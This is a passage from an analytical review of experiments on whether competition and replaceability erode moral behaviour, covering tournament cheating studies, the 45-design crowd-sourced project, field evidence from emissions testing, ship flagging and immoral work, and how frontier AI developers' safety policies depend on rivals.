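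The researchers offered other participants the same chances without a rival. Some had a passive bystander, who received whichever of the two prizes the participant did not. Others made reports that affected only themselves. The last column shows an estimate of how many of those who rolled LOW lied.

| Setting | People | Reported HIGH | Estimated liars among those with LOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | 298 | 57.4% | 36% |
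| No rival, bystander loses | 258 | 49.6% | 24% |
| No rival, no bystander | 247 | 53.9% | 31% |
| Contest, repeated in 2024 | 262 | 61.8% | 43% |
| Bystander, revised in 2024 | 249 | 52.6% | 29% |

The revised bystander version replaced the random draw with an earlier contestant's report, so participants had to guess how others behaved, just as contestants did. Across the two rounds combined, lying was about 13 percentage points more common in the contests than with a bystander, and the true difference probably lies between about 4 and 21 points. Dato and colleagues attribute this difference to a desire to win.

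The researchers excluded people who twice answered a question about the rules incorrectly, a departure from their preregistered plan. In the first round, they excluded 6% of contestants but 15% of those who had neither a rival nor a bystander. Removing people who misunderstood the game was reasonable, but uneven exclusions can make the groups less comparable. The second round replicated the main finding but used the same exclusions.

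People lied somewhat less when a bystander would lose money than when nobody would, but this difference could be due to chance. They also did not lie significantly more in the contest than in the version without a bystander. These data don't show whether dishonesty would increase if an employer replaced an individual bonus with a contest that offered the same reward for lying.

Feltovich (2018), in *The interaction between competition and unethical behaviour*, also found signs that money does not fully explain cheating. Participants acted as firms and could lie about a die roll that determined their costs. Monopolists gained more from lying than firms with a competitor, yet firms with a competitor lied more often, though the differences were not always statistically significant. Firms also charged lower prices when they could lie, even after allowing for the lower costs they reported.

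### When the rival can cheat too

Apart from wanting to win, participants in Dato and colleagues' contest may have lied more because their rival could lie too, whereas the bystander could not. Taking a prize from someone who may be cheating could feel less wrong than taking it from someone who cannot cheat, which would lower k, the cost of taking part. A separate group of raters did not support this idea, since they condemned lying in the contest at least as strongly as lying at a bystander's expense. But people can behave worse without changing their view of what is appropriate, as they did in the Amsterdam markets.

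In *Competition, Information, and the Erosion of Morals* (2022), Benistant and colleagues tested whether a rival's ability to cheat affects how much people cheat in a tournament. In one version, both players reported their own rolls. In another, a computer rolled for one player and recorded the result, so only the other could cheat. Participants inflated their scores more in the first version than under a piece rate, but this difference almost disappeared when the rival could not cheat.

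This suggests that competition encourages cheating largely because people expect their rivals to cheat. They may be defending themselves against an unfair contest, or using the rival's likely dishonesty as an excuse. The reason could also be purely financial. Someone who adds eight false points already has about a 92% chance of beating an honest rival, so adding more gains her very little. Adding more is still useful against a rival who may also have added eight.

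In a second experiment, Benistant and colleagues asked participants how common they thought cheating was. Participants underestimated it under both payment schemes, but less so in the tournament. Seeing the other person's reports after every roll increased cheating under the piece rate, where the information did not affect pay. It did not increase cheating overall in the tournament, although people there responded to how honest their rival seemed.

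*Competition and cheating*, a study of moral awareness, tests whether competition leads people to cheat because they want to win or because it makes them less likely to notice that a choice is a moral one. Its results favour the second explanation. Falk and Szech had suggested something similar when they argued that haggling draws attention away from the mouse. The psychological cause remains unsettled, since each of these studies supports a different one.

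### Cheating for rank alone

People may also cheat when winning earns them nothing. In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (Charness, Masclet and Villeval, 2014), 585 participants in France were put in groups of three and decoded numbers into letters. Everyone earned the equivalent of €1 in each of ten rounds, however well they did. Showing people their rank raised average output from 23.2 correct answers per round to 28.8.

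In some groups, participants could then pay 5 cents a point to raise their own score. In others, they could pay the same amount to lower someone else's. In certain groups, the best performers also received a gold medal on the screen, and the worst received a donkey hat.

| Option | Used it at least once, without medals | Used it at least once, with medals |
|---|---|---|
| Raise own score | 35.0% | 41.3% |
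| Lower another's score | 34.7% | 51.4% |

Most people used these options only occasionally, and fewer than one in six did so in an average round. Those who did typically spent between a fifth and just over a quarter of their pay for that round. They bought more points when they were tied with someone, and sabotaged mainly the person ranked directly above them. So even without a prize, people were most willing to interfere when a few points could change the order.

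The chance to sabotage others lowered output mainly by discouraging work. Without medals, average output was 28.8 when people saw only the rankings and 25.1 when they could also sabotage one another. Nearly 90% of that drop came from lower scores before any sabotage took place.

It is less clear that this behaviour was dishonest, because participants were allowed to buy points and group members could see when someone had raised her own score. Dato and colleagues also point out that the experiment lacks a control for other motives, since nobody had the chance to buy points without seeing the rankings. However, they cite a 2019 die-rolling study by Charness and others in which people without rivals showed no sign of cheating when their reports did not affect their pay. This makes it more plausible that rank was the motive here.

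People may be more reluctant to tell outright lies about a rival. Rigdon and D'Esterre (2015), in *The effects of competition on the nature of cheating behavior*, compared tournaments in which people marked their own work with tournaments in which they marked their opponent's. According to Faravelli and colleagues, Rigdon and D'Esterre found that people were more willing to inflate their own results than to mark down someone else's.

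### Who chooses to compete

Researchers usually assign people to tournaments at random, but athletes, politicians and company founders choose to compete. Faravelli and colleagues studied this choice with 119 participants in Queensland. Each had five minutes to find pairs of numbers that added up to 10 in 20 grids. Only ten of the grids had a solution, so even participants who solved all ten could claim to have solved more.

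Under the piece rate, every reported solution earned one Australian dollar. In the tournament, the person in each pair who reported more solutions earned two dollars per reported solution, and the other earned nothing. Everyone tried both schemes, in different orders, then chose one for a final round.

In the first round, 36% of people lied under the piece rate and 68% lied in the tournament. On average, they overstated their results by 1.4 solutions under the piece rate and 5.4 in the tournament. They also solved fewer grids in the tournament, 2.7 compared with 4.2. Starting with the tournament seemed to have a lasting effect, since 55% of the people who did so lied when they later worked under the piece rate.

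The tournament also made lying more profitable. Suppose a participant solved five grids and has a 50% chance of winning. Falsely claiming a sixth would raise that chance to 60% and her expected earnings from 0.5 × $10 = $5 to 0.6 × $12 = $7.20. The lie is worth $2.20, compared with $1 under the piece rate. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of contest increases cheating, but not that competition would do so if lying paid the same amount under both schemes.

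When people could choose between the two schemes, 40% of those who had lied under both picked the tournament, compared with 24% of those who had never lied. Faravelli and colleagues conclude that dishonest people are more likely to enter tournaments, which would add to the cheating that the contest itself causes.

The evidence for this is weaker than for the effect of the contest. The two groups had only about 43 and 33 people, and a gap of that size could arise by chance. The link is statistically significant in regressions that account for gender, attitude to risk and other traits, but the researchers calculated the margins of error by treating each session as a unit. With only about four sessions, such margins are unreliable and often too narrow.

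Participants' explanations are consistent with this. Of those who said they planned to be dishonest, 80% chose the tournament, while none of those who said they expected others to be dishonest chose it. Only about 11 people gave each reason, but if the pattern is general, a contest's reputation for cheating could become accurate by driving honest people away.

Some honest people still chose to enter the tournament. Those who had never lied solved an average of 2.4 grids when the researchers assigned them to the tournament and 5.0 when they chose it. Their effort helped raise output in the chosen tournament to the level of the piece rate, although this group had only about eight people.

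## Forty-five designs for one question

The tournament experiments are hard to compare because each research team chose its own task, prizes and measure of cheating. To find out how much such choices matter, Huber, Dreber and colleagues had 45 independent teams each design an experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, then ran all 45 at once with 18,123 participants (*Competition and moral behavior*, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2023). Competition made behaviour slightly worse on average, but the effect varied so much between designs that no single experiment could have settled the question.

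### Choosing the designs

According to the #ManyDesigns project website, *Competition and Moral Behavior*, the coordinators filed their plan in April 2021, before they invited any teams. Each team had one or two members and needed at least one PhD and some experience with experiments. Of the 102 teams that passed the screening, 95 submitted a design, and the coordinators drew 50 at random. Four teams never delivered their software and one design could not be run online, which left 45.

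Every design had to compare a group that competed with a group that did not, and use real money and no deception. Sessions could last at most 15 minutes, with an average bonus of no more than £1.70. Within those limits, teams decided what counted as competition and as moral behaviour.

In January 2022, the coordinators recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and randomly assigned about 400 to each design. Differences between the results therefore can't come from teams recruiting different kinds of people. Teams also filed their analysis plans in advance and became co-authors whatever they found, so a disappointing result could not go unreported, as it can in ordinary research.

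### What the teams tested

Huber and colleagues describe three designs in detail. In the first, people solved puzzles for five minutes and earned 10p for each solution they reported. Competitors could also win 70p by reporting more solutions than a randomly chosen rival. The team measured how much people exaggerated. In the second, people moved sliders to their midpoints, and in the competitive version the best of 25 won £10. Everyone then decided how much of 50p to give to charity. In the third, people could win symbolic medals for encoding words into numbers. They could then pay a little to raise or lower the earnings of others in their group.

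The puzzle contest rewards lying directly. In the other two designs, the moral choice comes after the contest and cannot affect who wins, so they test whether having competed changes how people behave next. Moral behaviour affected the chance of winning in 26 of the 45 designs, and winning brought money in 35. To measure morality, 23 designs used cheating or deception, nine used donations to charity, nine used generosity to other participants and four used something else.

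None of the three designs makes participants replaceable. If someone keeps the 50p, nobody else gets to decide about it, so giving it away is certain to make a difference. Huber and colleagues did not classify the designs by replaceability, so there is no count of how many tested the replacement excuse. Testing it in a large market was difficult because participants could interact live only in groups of two or four, too few for a market like the ten-person one in Amsterdam. The pooled result is therefore evidence about competition in general but provides almost no evidence about the excuse.

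### Putting the results on one scale

Pence given to charity and puzzles falsely reported have no common unit. Huber and colleagues converted each result to Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ from one another. Suppose people who don't compete give an average of 20p, competitors give 18.5p, and the standard deviation is 15p. Then

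d = (18.5 − 20) / 15 = −0.1

A negative number means that competitors behaved worse. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect.

The coordinators first analysed the data using the method each team had chosen. They then applied one simple comparison to every design, without exclusions or adjustments, so that differences in statistical method would not be mistaken for differences between designs.

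| | Teams' own analyses | One standard analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled effect (d) | −0.085 | −0.086 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.147 to −0.022 | −0.144 to −0.027 |
| Standard deviation of true effects | 0.185 | 0.169 |
| Designs with worse behaviour (p < 0.05) | 8 | 7 |
| Designs with better behaviour (p < 0.05) | 2 | 2 |

Huber and colleagues had set a strict threshold of p < 0.005 for statistical significance. The standard analysis met it (p = 0.004) and the other narrowly missed it (p = 0.008), but the two estimates are practically the same.

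An effect of this size is hard to notice. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor has about a 52.4% chance (confidence interval 50.8% to 54.1%) of behaving worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor, where 50% would mean no effect. If half of people would behave badly in a yes-or-no choice without competition, competition raises that share by about four percentage points. In the mouse experiment, the 26-point gap between people deciding alone and sellers trading in pairs is roughly half a standard deviation, about six times the effect of competition.

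### How much the effect depends on the design

Forty-five experiments would give somewhat different results by chance even if competition always had the same effect. Design heterogeneity is variation in the true effect between reasonable experiments on the same question, over and above chance. To detect it, Huber and colleagues used a statistic called Q, which adds up how far each result lies from the average, allowing for its precision. With 45 designs, chance alone would give a Q of about 44, and the standard analysis gave 161.5. The share of the variation that chance does not explain is

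(161.5 − 44) / 161.5 ≈ 73%

The true effects have a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If they follow a bell curve, 95% lie between about −0.42 and 0.25, and competition would worsen behaviour in roughly 70% of designs and improve it in the rest.

The 30% figure is somewhat doubtful because it depends on the assumed curve. Only two designs found better behaviour at the 5% level, and chance would produce about one even if competition had no effect. One of the two also passed the stricter threshold, but with 45 designs and no effect in any of them, there would still be about a one-in-nine chance of at least one positive result that strong. The data are also consistent with competition worsening behaviour in some designs and having no effect in most of the others.

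Differences in what teams counted as moral behaviour may explain a little of the variation. The table shows Huber and colleagues' estimates for each type of behaviour, using the standard analysis.

| Measure of moral behaviour | Designs | Effect of competition (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating or deception | 23 | −0.13 | −0.22 to −0.05 |
| Donations to charity | 9 | about 0 | −0.13 to 0.12 |
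| Generosity to other participants | 9 | 0.03 | −0.11 to 0.18 |
| Other | 4 | −0.25 | −0.45 to −0.05 |

Competition appears to have increased cheating without making people less generous. That would make sense if many of the cheating designs resembled the puzzle contest, where competing also raised the money people could gain by lying. But the evidence that the types differ is weak (p = 0.044 in one analysis and 0.076 in the other). It made no clear difference whether winning brought money or whether bad behaviour helped people win. Together, these three features explain only 6.4% of the design heterogeneity in the standard analysis, so most of it comes from details that nobody has identified.

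Poor designs could explain some of the variation in results. Before the data came in, each team rated ten other designs on how informative a test they would provide. The pooled effect was −0.043 in the better-rated half, which could easily be due to chance, and −0.132 in the other half. The difference could also be due to chance, and ratings did not predict results across the full set of designs. But effects varied less in the better-rated half, where the standard deviation of true effects was 0.098, compared with 0.212 in the other half.

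Uneven dropout may also have biased the results. If competition makes certain people quit, comparing those who remain can create an effect or hide one. About 8% of people who started an experiment did not finish, and the overall rate differed little between competitors and others. In four designs, however, the two groups dropped out at noticeably different rates, and the estimated declines in moral behaviour were much larger in those designs. Across the other 41, the estimated effect shrinks to −0.066.

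### Why a larger experiment would not help

A result from one design can miss the general effect in two ways. The participants may be unrepresentative by chance, and the design itself may be unusual. Recruiting more people reduces only the first kind of error. If σ is the standard error from sampling and τ is the standard deviation of true effects between designs, the standard error for the general question is

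√(σ² + τ²)

In this project, σ averaged 0.108 with about 400 participants, and τ was 0.169. The table shows the margin of error (1.96 times the combined standard error) for different ways of allocating the same effort.

| Study | Participants | Margin of error for the general effect |
|---|---|---|
| One design | 400 | ±0.39 |
| One design | 1,600 | ±0.35 |
| One design | 18,000 | ±0.33 |
| 45 designs | 18,000 | ±0.06 |

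Testing all 18,000 people with a single design would hardly have helped, because the result would still have depended on which design the researchers picked. If the effects of different designs follow the bell curve, about three designs in ten would give an effect in the opposite direction from the average, even with unlimited participants.

Huber and colleagues understate the problem when they write that a single design can at best have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.302 at the 5% level. That figure appears to include only the sampling error with 400 participants. Even with unlimited participants, the variation between designs (τ = 0.169) would make the detectable effect about 2.8 × 0.169 = 0.47, more than five times the pooled estimate.

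This matters only for someone who wants to generalise. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether a hypothesis holds for one particular design and whether it holds on average across all the designs that could reasonably test it. A large, careful experiment can answer the narrower question very well. The Amsterdam market experiment is good evidence about what happens when traders in that market can take over one another's sales, but much weaker evidence about markets in general.

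Holzmeister and colleagues also calculate how much a single significant result should change someone's mind. Suppose 30% of the hypotheses researchers test are true, and experiments have a 90% chance of detecting a true one. If design made no difference, a significant result would be right 88.5% of the time. If differences between studies double the standard error, which is close to what happened in the competition project, the figure would fall to 49.2%.

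The competition project may even be a mild case of results varying with design. Holzmeister and colleagues compared 11 estimates of design heterogeneity, one from the competition project and ten from a 2020 project by Landy and colleagues on five hypotheses in psychology. The competition project had the smallest heterogeneity relative to sampling error. Running the same experiment on different populations usually changed the results much less than redesigning it did. But two projects are a weak basis for a general rule, as Holzmeister and colleagues acknowledge.

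### Whether the question is too broad

Ozan Isler, a member of one of the 45 teams, wrote in The Conversation that the question may be too general to answer without a particular context. A contest for medals and a contest for £10 may have little in common, even though both are called competitions. If so, results should vary widely between designs, and that variation need not mean that individual experiments are unreliable.

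Huber and colleagues reply that earlier researchers asked equally broad questions and answered them with one design. Falk and Szech asked whether market interaction erodes moral values, not whether a double auction makes people more likely to kill a mouse. This is a fair criticism of how economists have worded their conclusions, but it doesn't give the pooled figure a clear meaning. The average reflects the experiments that the teams happened to propose, within limits on time and money, and not the mix of competition that people face in their lives. About half of the teams studied cheating, and if most had studied donations instead, the estimate might have been close to zero.

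The restrictions probably also affected the results. Participants competed online against strangers for small sums, and Huber and colleagues warn that laboratory or field experiments might produce different results. They also think their restrictions may have made the designs more alike than those in the wider literature, in which case 0.169 is too low.

A later project used the same approach for a narrower question, testing 55 ways of increasing support for a carbon price on almost 20,000 US residents (Holzknecht, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2026, *Fifty-five Crowd-Sourced Designs Assessing Carbon Pricing Support*). One team had people talk to a chatbot about carbon taxes for four minutes, and another had them write a letter to future generations (Schwaiger, Holzknecht and colleagues, 2025, *Collective Evidence on Behavioral Interventions Targeting Carbon Pricing Support*). Support rose by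 between 1.1 and 2.4 percentage points, depending on the measure.

The true effects varied less than in the competition project, with standard deviations between 0.07 and 0.12. One likely reason is that all the teams were trying to change the same thing, whereas each earlier team had chosen its own version of both competition and morality. The variation was still about as large as the average effects, which ranged from 0.04 to 0.08.

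Holzknecht and colleagues also asked the teams to predict the results, and the teams greatly overestimated the effects of their own and one another's interventions. Schwaiger and colleagues found that the teams' ratings of how informative a design was did not predict its effect. Testing several designs is therefore more reliable than trusting experts' confidence in one.

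## Evidence from real markets and workplaces

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely control whether someone else would step in when a person refuses. The closest field studies compare places with more or less competition, follow firms over time, or record who takes which job. None of them varied whether a person who refused would be replaced, so they offer only indirect evidence on the replacement excuse.

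Researchers also find it harder to tell in the field why conduct gets worse. Suppose four of a town's ten garages cheat on car inspections, and after competition increases, six do. Two honest garages may have started cheating, which is adaptation. Two honest garages may have lost their customers to cheats and closed, which is displacement. Or two honest owners may have retired, and other honest people may have decided against entering such a business, which is sorting. Only adaptation requires anyone to behave worse than before. Displacement resembles market selection in the Amsterdam experiment, and sorting resembles what happened in Queensland, where dishonest participants appeared to prefer tournaments.

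### Emissions tests in New York

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages and dealers to perform them. The state sets the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations cannot compete by charging less. But they can pass a car that should fail, for example by erasing the fault codes stored in its computer. They have a reason to, because owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year, and a regular customer's repairs can be worth thousands of dollars.

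Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. They counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and adjusted for the area, the year, and each car's model, age and mileage. The table shows how the pass rate changed with each additional rival.

| Tests | Change per extra rival, in percentage points |
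|---|---|
| All | +0.09 |
| Cars from 2000 or earlier | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | about 0 |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | −0.06 (could be chance) |
| Stations that test only their owner's fleet | −0.82 |

The average effect is small, but only 7% of cars failed. One more rival therefore led to a pass for about one in 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. Bennett and colleagues estimate that nearby competition produced at least 39,000 extra passes in four years.

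The difference between older and newer cars is the best evidence of cheating. After someone erases the fault codes, a car's computer needs time to complete its self-checks again. The test allows two incomplete checks for cars from 2000 or earlier but only one for newer cars, so erasing the codes to pass is much easier with older cars. Rivals made a difference only for these older cars.

The fleet stations are a weaker comparison than they first appear. They test vehicles such as police cars and cannot lose customers, so competition should have little effect on their pass rate. As Bennett and colleagues expected, the rate did not rise with the number of nearby stations, but it fell considerably. Either fleet vehicles are too different from other cars, or something else about crowded areas makes cars fail more often. If the second explanation is right, the study may understate the effect of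 competition.

Bennett and colleagues also write that new stations lead the "race to the bottom", but their estimates support this only for new stations with at least five nearby rivals. About 6% of all stations had that many. With no rivals nearby, new stations had a pass rate almost one percentage point lower than established ones, and each rival narrowed that gap by 0.22 points.

The main analysis compares different stations instead of following each one as rivals opened nearby, so it cannot show whether stations changed their behavior, displaced one another or sorted into different locations. Many stations opened or closed during the four years, and a fifth of them closed. Stations also choose where to open, and Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot firmly establish cause and effect.

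Inspectors provide better evidence of adaptation. Bennett and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Pierce and Snyder, which found that inspectors who changed jobs conformed to the pass rate of their new station. Inspectors are paid almost entirely by the hour, so they had little direct financial reason to do this, though they may have been following a manager's wishes.

In the decision rule, a nearby rival raises m, the money at stake, because a dissatisfied customer can easily go elsewhere. It also lowers p, the chance that refusing prevents the harm, because the other station may pass the car. The stations may therefore have cheated for the money without using the replacement excuse. Either way, the result fits Dewatripont and Tirole's prediction that competition erodes ethics when a regulator fixes the price and customers like the corner-cutting.

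### Ships that change flags

A ship must follow the safety, labour and environmental laws of the country whose flag it flies. Some countries, known as flags of convenience, register foreign ships for a fee and often regulate them lightly. A country with strict rules is easy to replace, since an owner who dislikes them can register the ship elsewhere.

Ziegler and colleagues cite Vuillemey's *Evading Corporate Responsibilities* (2020) as evidence that countries relax their rules to attract ships. But Vuillemey mainly studied shipowners' choices. The study measures a flag's quality largely by how many international conventions the country had ratified by August 2020, and a count from a single date cannot show that any country lowered its standards.

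Shipowners increasingly registered their ships under flags of convenience. Between 1980 and 2019, the share of the world's tonnage under these flags rose from 30% to 55%, counting the flags listed by a transport workers' federation. Under a broader definition, the share among container ships rose from 20% to 82%.

Vuillemey traced 1,715 large ships from construction until they were scrapped or lost, to find out whether owners had changed their behaviour or different owners had taken over the industry. When ships and owners were compared only with themselves over time, the use of flags of convenience was 12 to 13 percentage points higher in the 2010s than before 1990. Vuillemey concludes that owners actively switched flags and that changes in the mix of ships and owners also contributed to the increase.

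However, this comparison does not adjust for a ship's age. Any ship that sailed in both periods was older in the second, and Vuillemey finds that ships move to laxer flags as they age. Part of the 12 to 13 points may therefore reflect ageing ships rather than a change in how owners behave.

Two other results suggest that owners respond to financial pressure. After accounting for age, ships were more likely to move to a flag of convenience when freight rates were low. Owners who lost a ship at sea were more likely to change the flags of their other ships within three months, though the evidence is weak. The money saved by switching could explain both results, even if owners did not believe that someone else would cause the harm anyway.

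Standards can fall across the shipping industry even if no established registry lowers its own, because shipowners can buy flags from newcomers. These newcomers seem to have been important in the scrapping of ships. Most large ships end up on beaches in Bangladesh, India or Pakistan, where workers dismantle them in dangerous and polluting conditions. In 2005, none of the scrapped ships in Vuillemey's data had changed flags in their last three months, but in 2019, 55% had. Palau, which had less than 0.001% of the world's fleet, supplied almost 60% of these last-minute flags in 2019. According to *Flags of Convenience*, by the campaign group NGO Shipbreaking Platform, registries such as those of Palau and Comoros compete by offering cheap "last voyage" packages.

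The ease of switching flags also weakens regulation. Since the end of 2018, the European Union has required large ships flying its members' flags to use approved recycling yards, but an owner can escape the rule by changing the flag before scrapping the ship. Port inspections are harder to avoid because they can cover any ship that enters, whatever its flag.

### Who takes immoral work

Someone who turns down a job on moral grounds usually expects the employer to hire someone else. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) examined who takes such jobs and what employers have to pay them. The study combined Swiss labour market data with people's ratings of how immoral various industries are. Industries that people considered immoral paid higher wages, even after adjusting for many characteristics of the workers and jobs.

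Such industries may also pay more because their jobs have other drawbacks, so Schneider and colleagues ran two laboratory experiments in which only the morality of the job varied. Workers stated the lowest wage they would accept. The immoral job required them to make a dishonest statement and reduce a donation to a good cause, while the neutral job involved almost identical tasks without the lie or the harm. The immoral job paid more, and the difference persisted as workers gained experience.

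The researchers also measured, outside the labour market, how averse each person was to acting immorally. Less averse people got the immoral job more often but were no more likely to get the neutral one, which is clear evidence of sorting. The evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker because it consists of survey answers, in which less averse people said they were more willing to work in industries that others consider immoral.

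The second experiment comes close to testing the replacement excuse directly. Schneider and colleagues fixed the number of people who would get the immoral job, so a worker who held back could not reduce that number. Workers who took the job could give up some of their pay to reduce the harm. A person who cared only about outcomes should therefore have been as keen to get this job as a job that did good. Yet people with stronger morals held back from the immoral job.

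In the decision rule, only k, the cost of taking part, can explain this restraint. In the unlimited Amsterdam markets, k seemed to be below 20 cents for most people. Schneider and colleagues made the job more uncomfortable by requiring a lie and revealing who took the job, so fear of looking bad may have added to k. Other people usually know who does a real job too, which suggests that the excuse may work less well for employees than for anonymous traders.

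An example shows how replacement works when wages can adjust. An employer needs four people, and ten equally skilled people are available. The first would do the job for the normal wage, the second wants 1 franc an hour extra because of moral discomfort, the third wants 2, and so on up to 9. To fill the jobs, the employer has to pay all four 3 francs extra. Suppose the second person learns more about the work and now wants 8. She leaves, the employer raises the extra pay to 4 francs, and the fifth person takes her place.

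The harm continues, as the excuse predicts. The woman who left is right that her replacement will be less scrupulous than she now is, but the new worker has more scruples than any of the three colleagues who stayed, because everyone with fewer scruples already worked there. Her departure also raises the wage bill by 4 francs an hour, and an employer who responded by hiring fewer people would do less harm. Real replacements may be less scrupulous than this one, because people also differ in their skills and their other job offers.

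Sorting also had a good effect in the experiment. People in the immoral job spent money to reduce its harm more often than people in a beneficial job spent money to increase its benefit. Schneider and colleagues had not expected this, and they suggest that the immoral job's higher wages may have made its workers more generous, or that the workers wanted to make up for what they had done.

### Growing up near a market

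In *The moral costs of markets*, Callais, Harris and Borchard (2022) test the idea that markets make people's morals worse, which they call the deterioration hypothesis. Several studies of whole communities suggest the opposite. In 2010, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues reported that, in economic experiments with diverse populations around the world, people who bought more of their calories in markets tended to behave more fairly.

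Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. Groups that used money and traded with other communities had stories that placed more emphasis on helping others, on trust, and on moral rules that apply to everyone. Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco (2022) found a similar pattern among 543 people in 13 villages in Greenland, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022). People who took part in markets behaved more morally towards anonymous strangers and treated them much like fellow villagers, while the others favoured fellow villagers.

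These findings are mainly correlations. Markets may grow more easily where people already trust strangers, and people who are honest with strangers may be more likely to choose market work.

*Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules* (Rustagi, 2024) offers stronger evidence from the Arsi Oromo people of Ethiopia. Their livestock markets grew out of military camps whose locations Emperor Menelik had chosen for defense rather than trade. Rustagi compared people who belonged to the same clan and used the same market but lived at different distances from it, ranging from one to five hours' walk.

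In Rustagi's experiment, 720 people from 52 settlement groups played in anonymous pairs. Each player had 6 birr and could put any part of it into a common pot, which Rustagi increased by half and split equally between the two. A player got back only 0.75 birr for each birr she put in, but if both put in everything, each ended up with 9 birr. Players also said how much they would contribute for each amount their partner might give. Rustagi scored how closely each player's contributions followed the partner's, giving zero to someone who never contributed and one to someone whose contributions ranked in exactly the same order as the partner's.

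The average score was 0.50, and it fell by 0.18 for each additional 1.1 hours' walk from the market. People who lived farther away also spent about 6 fewer hours a month guarding their group's forest against outsiders, compared with an average of 28.

Sorting is unlikely to explain the results, since Arsi families rarely leave their ancestral land. But the markets are about a century old and Rustagi did not follow anyone over time, so the results suggest that communities adapted but do not show that individuals changed.

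The type of market also mattered. Buyers cannot easily tell whether a cow is healthy, so strangers need some trust to trade livestock. Living close to other markets, where buyers could check the goods more easily, had no clear effect on cooperation. Markets may therefore encourage good conduct when trade depends on it, but this does not show that they improve morals in general.

These findings are compatible with moral erosion in the laboratory because they mostly concern how people treat those they deal with. A cattle trader has a reason to be honest with buyers, but that gives him no reason to protect an outsider whom the trade harms. The cooperation Rustagi measured may even make people more likely to use the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. Someone who contributes only when others do will stop if she expects them to stop, much like the traders in Riehm and colleagues' market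 who would stay out only if enough others did.

Studies that use random assignment can rule out sorting, and their results are mixed. In *Markets and Morality*, Chen and Reinhart assigned workers in several countries to different market conditions. In low-income countries, tournament pay strengthened workers' commitment to moral rules, especially towards outsiders. It also increased donations by productive workers but reduced donations by less productive ones. In higher-income countries, tournament pay weakened the commitment to moral rules and had no significant effect on donations.

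Jaravel, Ngoma and colleagues (2022), in *Markets and the Making of 'Modern' Sensibilities?*, planned a similar test of market access itself. A local organisation would provide weekly motorbike taxis, assigned at random, from villages in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to the largest market in the city of Kananga. This design can show whether access to a market changes people's values, but not whether traders accept more harm when someone else could take their place.

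## What the experiments can say about frontier AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models, and both say that such models could do severe harm. Both also state in their safety policies that how cautious they are may depend on their rivals. This resembles the excuse that someone else would do it anyway, but the laboratory results don't directly apply to AI companies. Huber and colleagues found that the effect of competition varied widely across 45 experimental designs that tested the same question, and an AI company differs from a laboratory experiment far more than those designs differed from one another. The reasoning behind the results may still apply to AI if the facts it depends on hold there too.

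### Rivals in the developers' own policies

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the next day.

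The clause is narrower than the excuse that someone else would do it anyway, because it applies only after a rival has released something dangerous. But in the charity experiment by Falk, Neuber and Szech, restraint collapsed once someone had cancelled the donation. If two developers both keep the promise to stay more protective, it should stop them from undercutting each other. But it still allows all the others to be only slightly more careful than the least careful developer, much as intense competition does in Dewatripont and Tirole's model.

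The clause may not last, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI was still applying the existing framework to its new model, Astra, on 1 September (*Path to Astra*).

Anthropic changed its approach to rivals more thoroughly. Its earlier policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes as a commitment to pause. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and says Anthropic cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

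Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company adds that this has not happened yet. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer.

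The policy still includes commitments that depend on what competitors do. Some apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no rival will soon | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
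| All rivals with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary |
| A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A careless rival is close behind | No specific commitment, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

Anthropic thus promises to delay when its restraint would probably make a difference, either because nobody is about to replace it or because its rivals are being careful too. Someone who cares only about outcomes would act the same way under the decision rule, where p is the chance that refusing prevents the harm.

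The second commitment also resembles the conditional traders' choice in Riehm and colleagues' market, where they stayed out only if enough others did. The commitment requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If two developers with weak safeguards both adopted it, neither would have to improve first.

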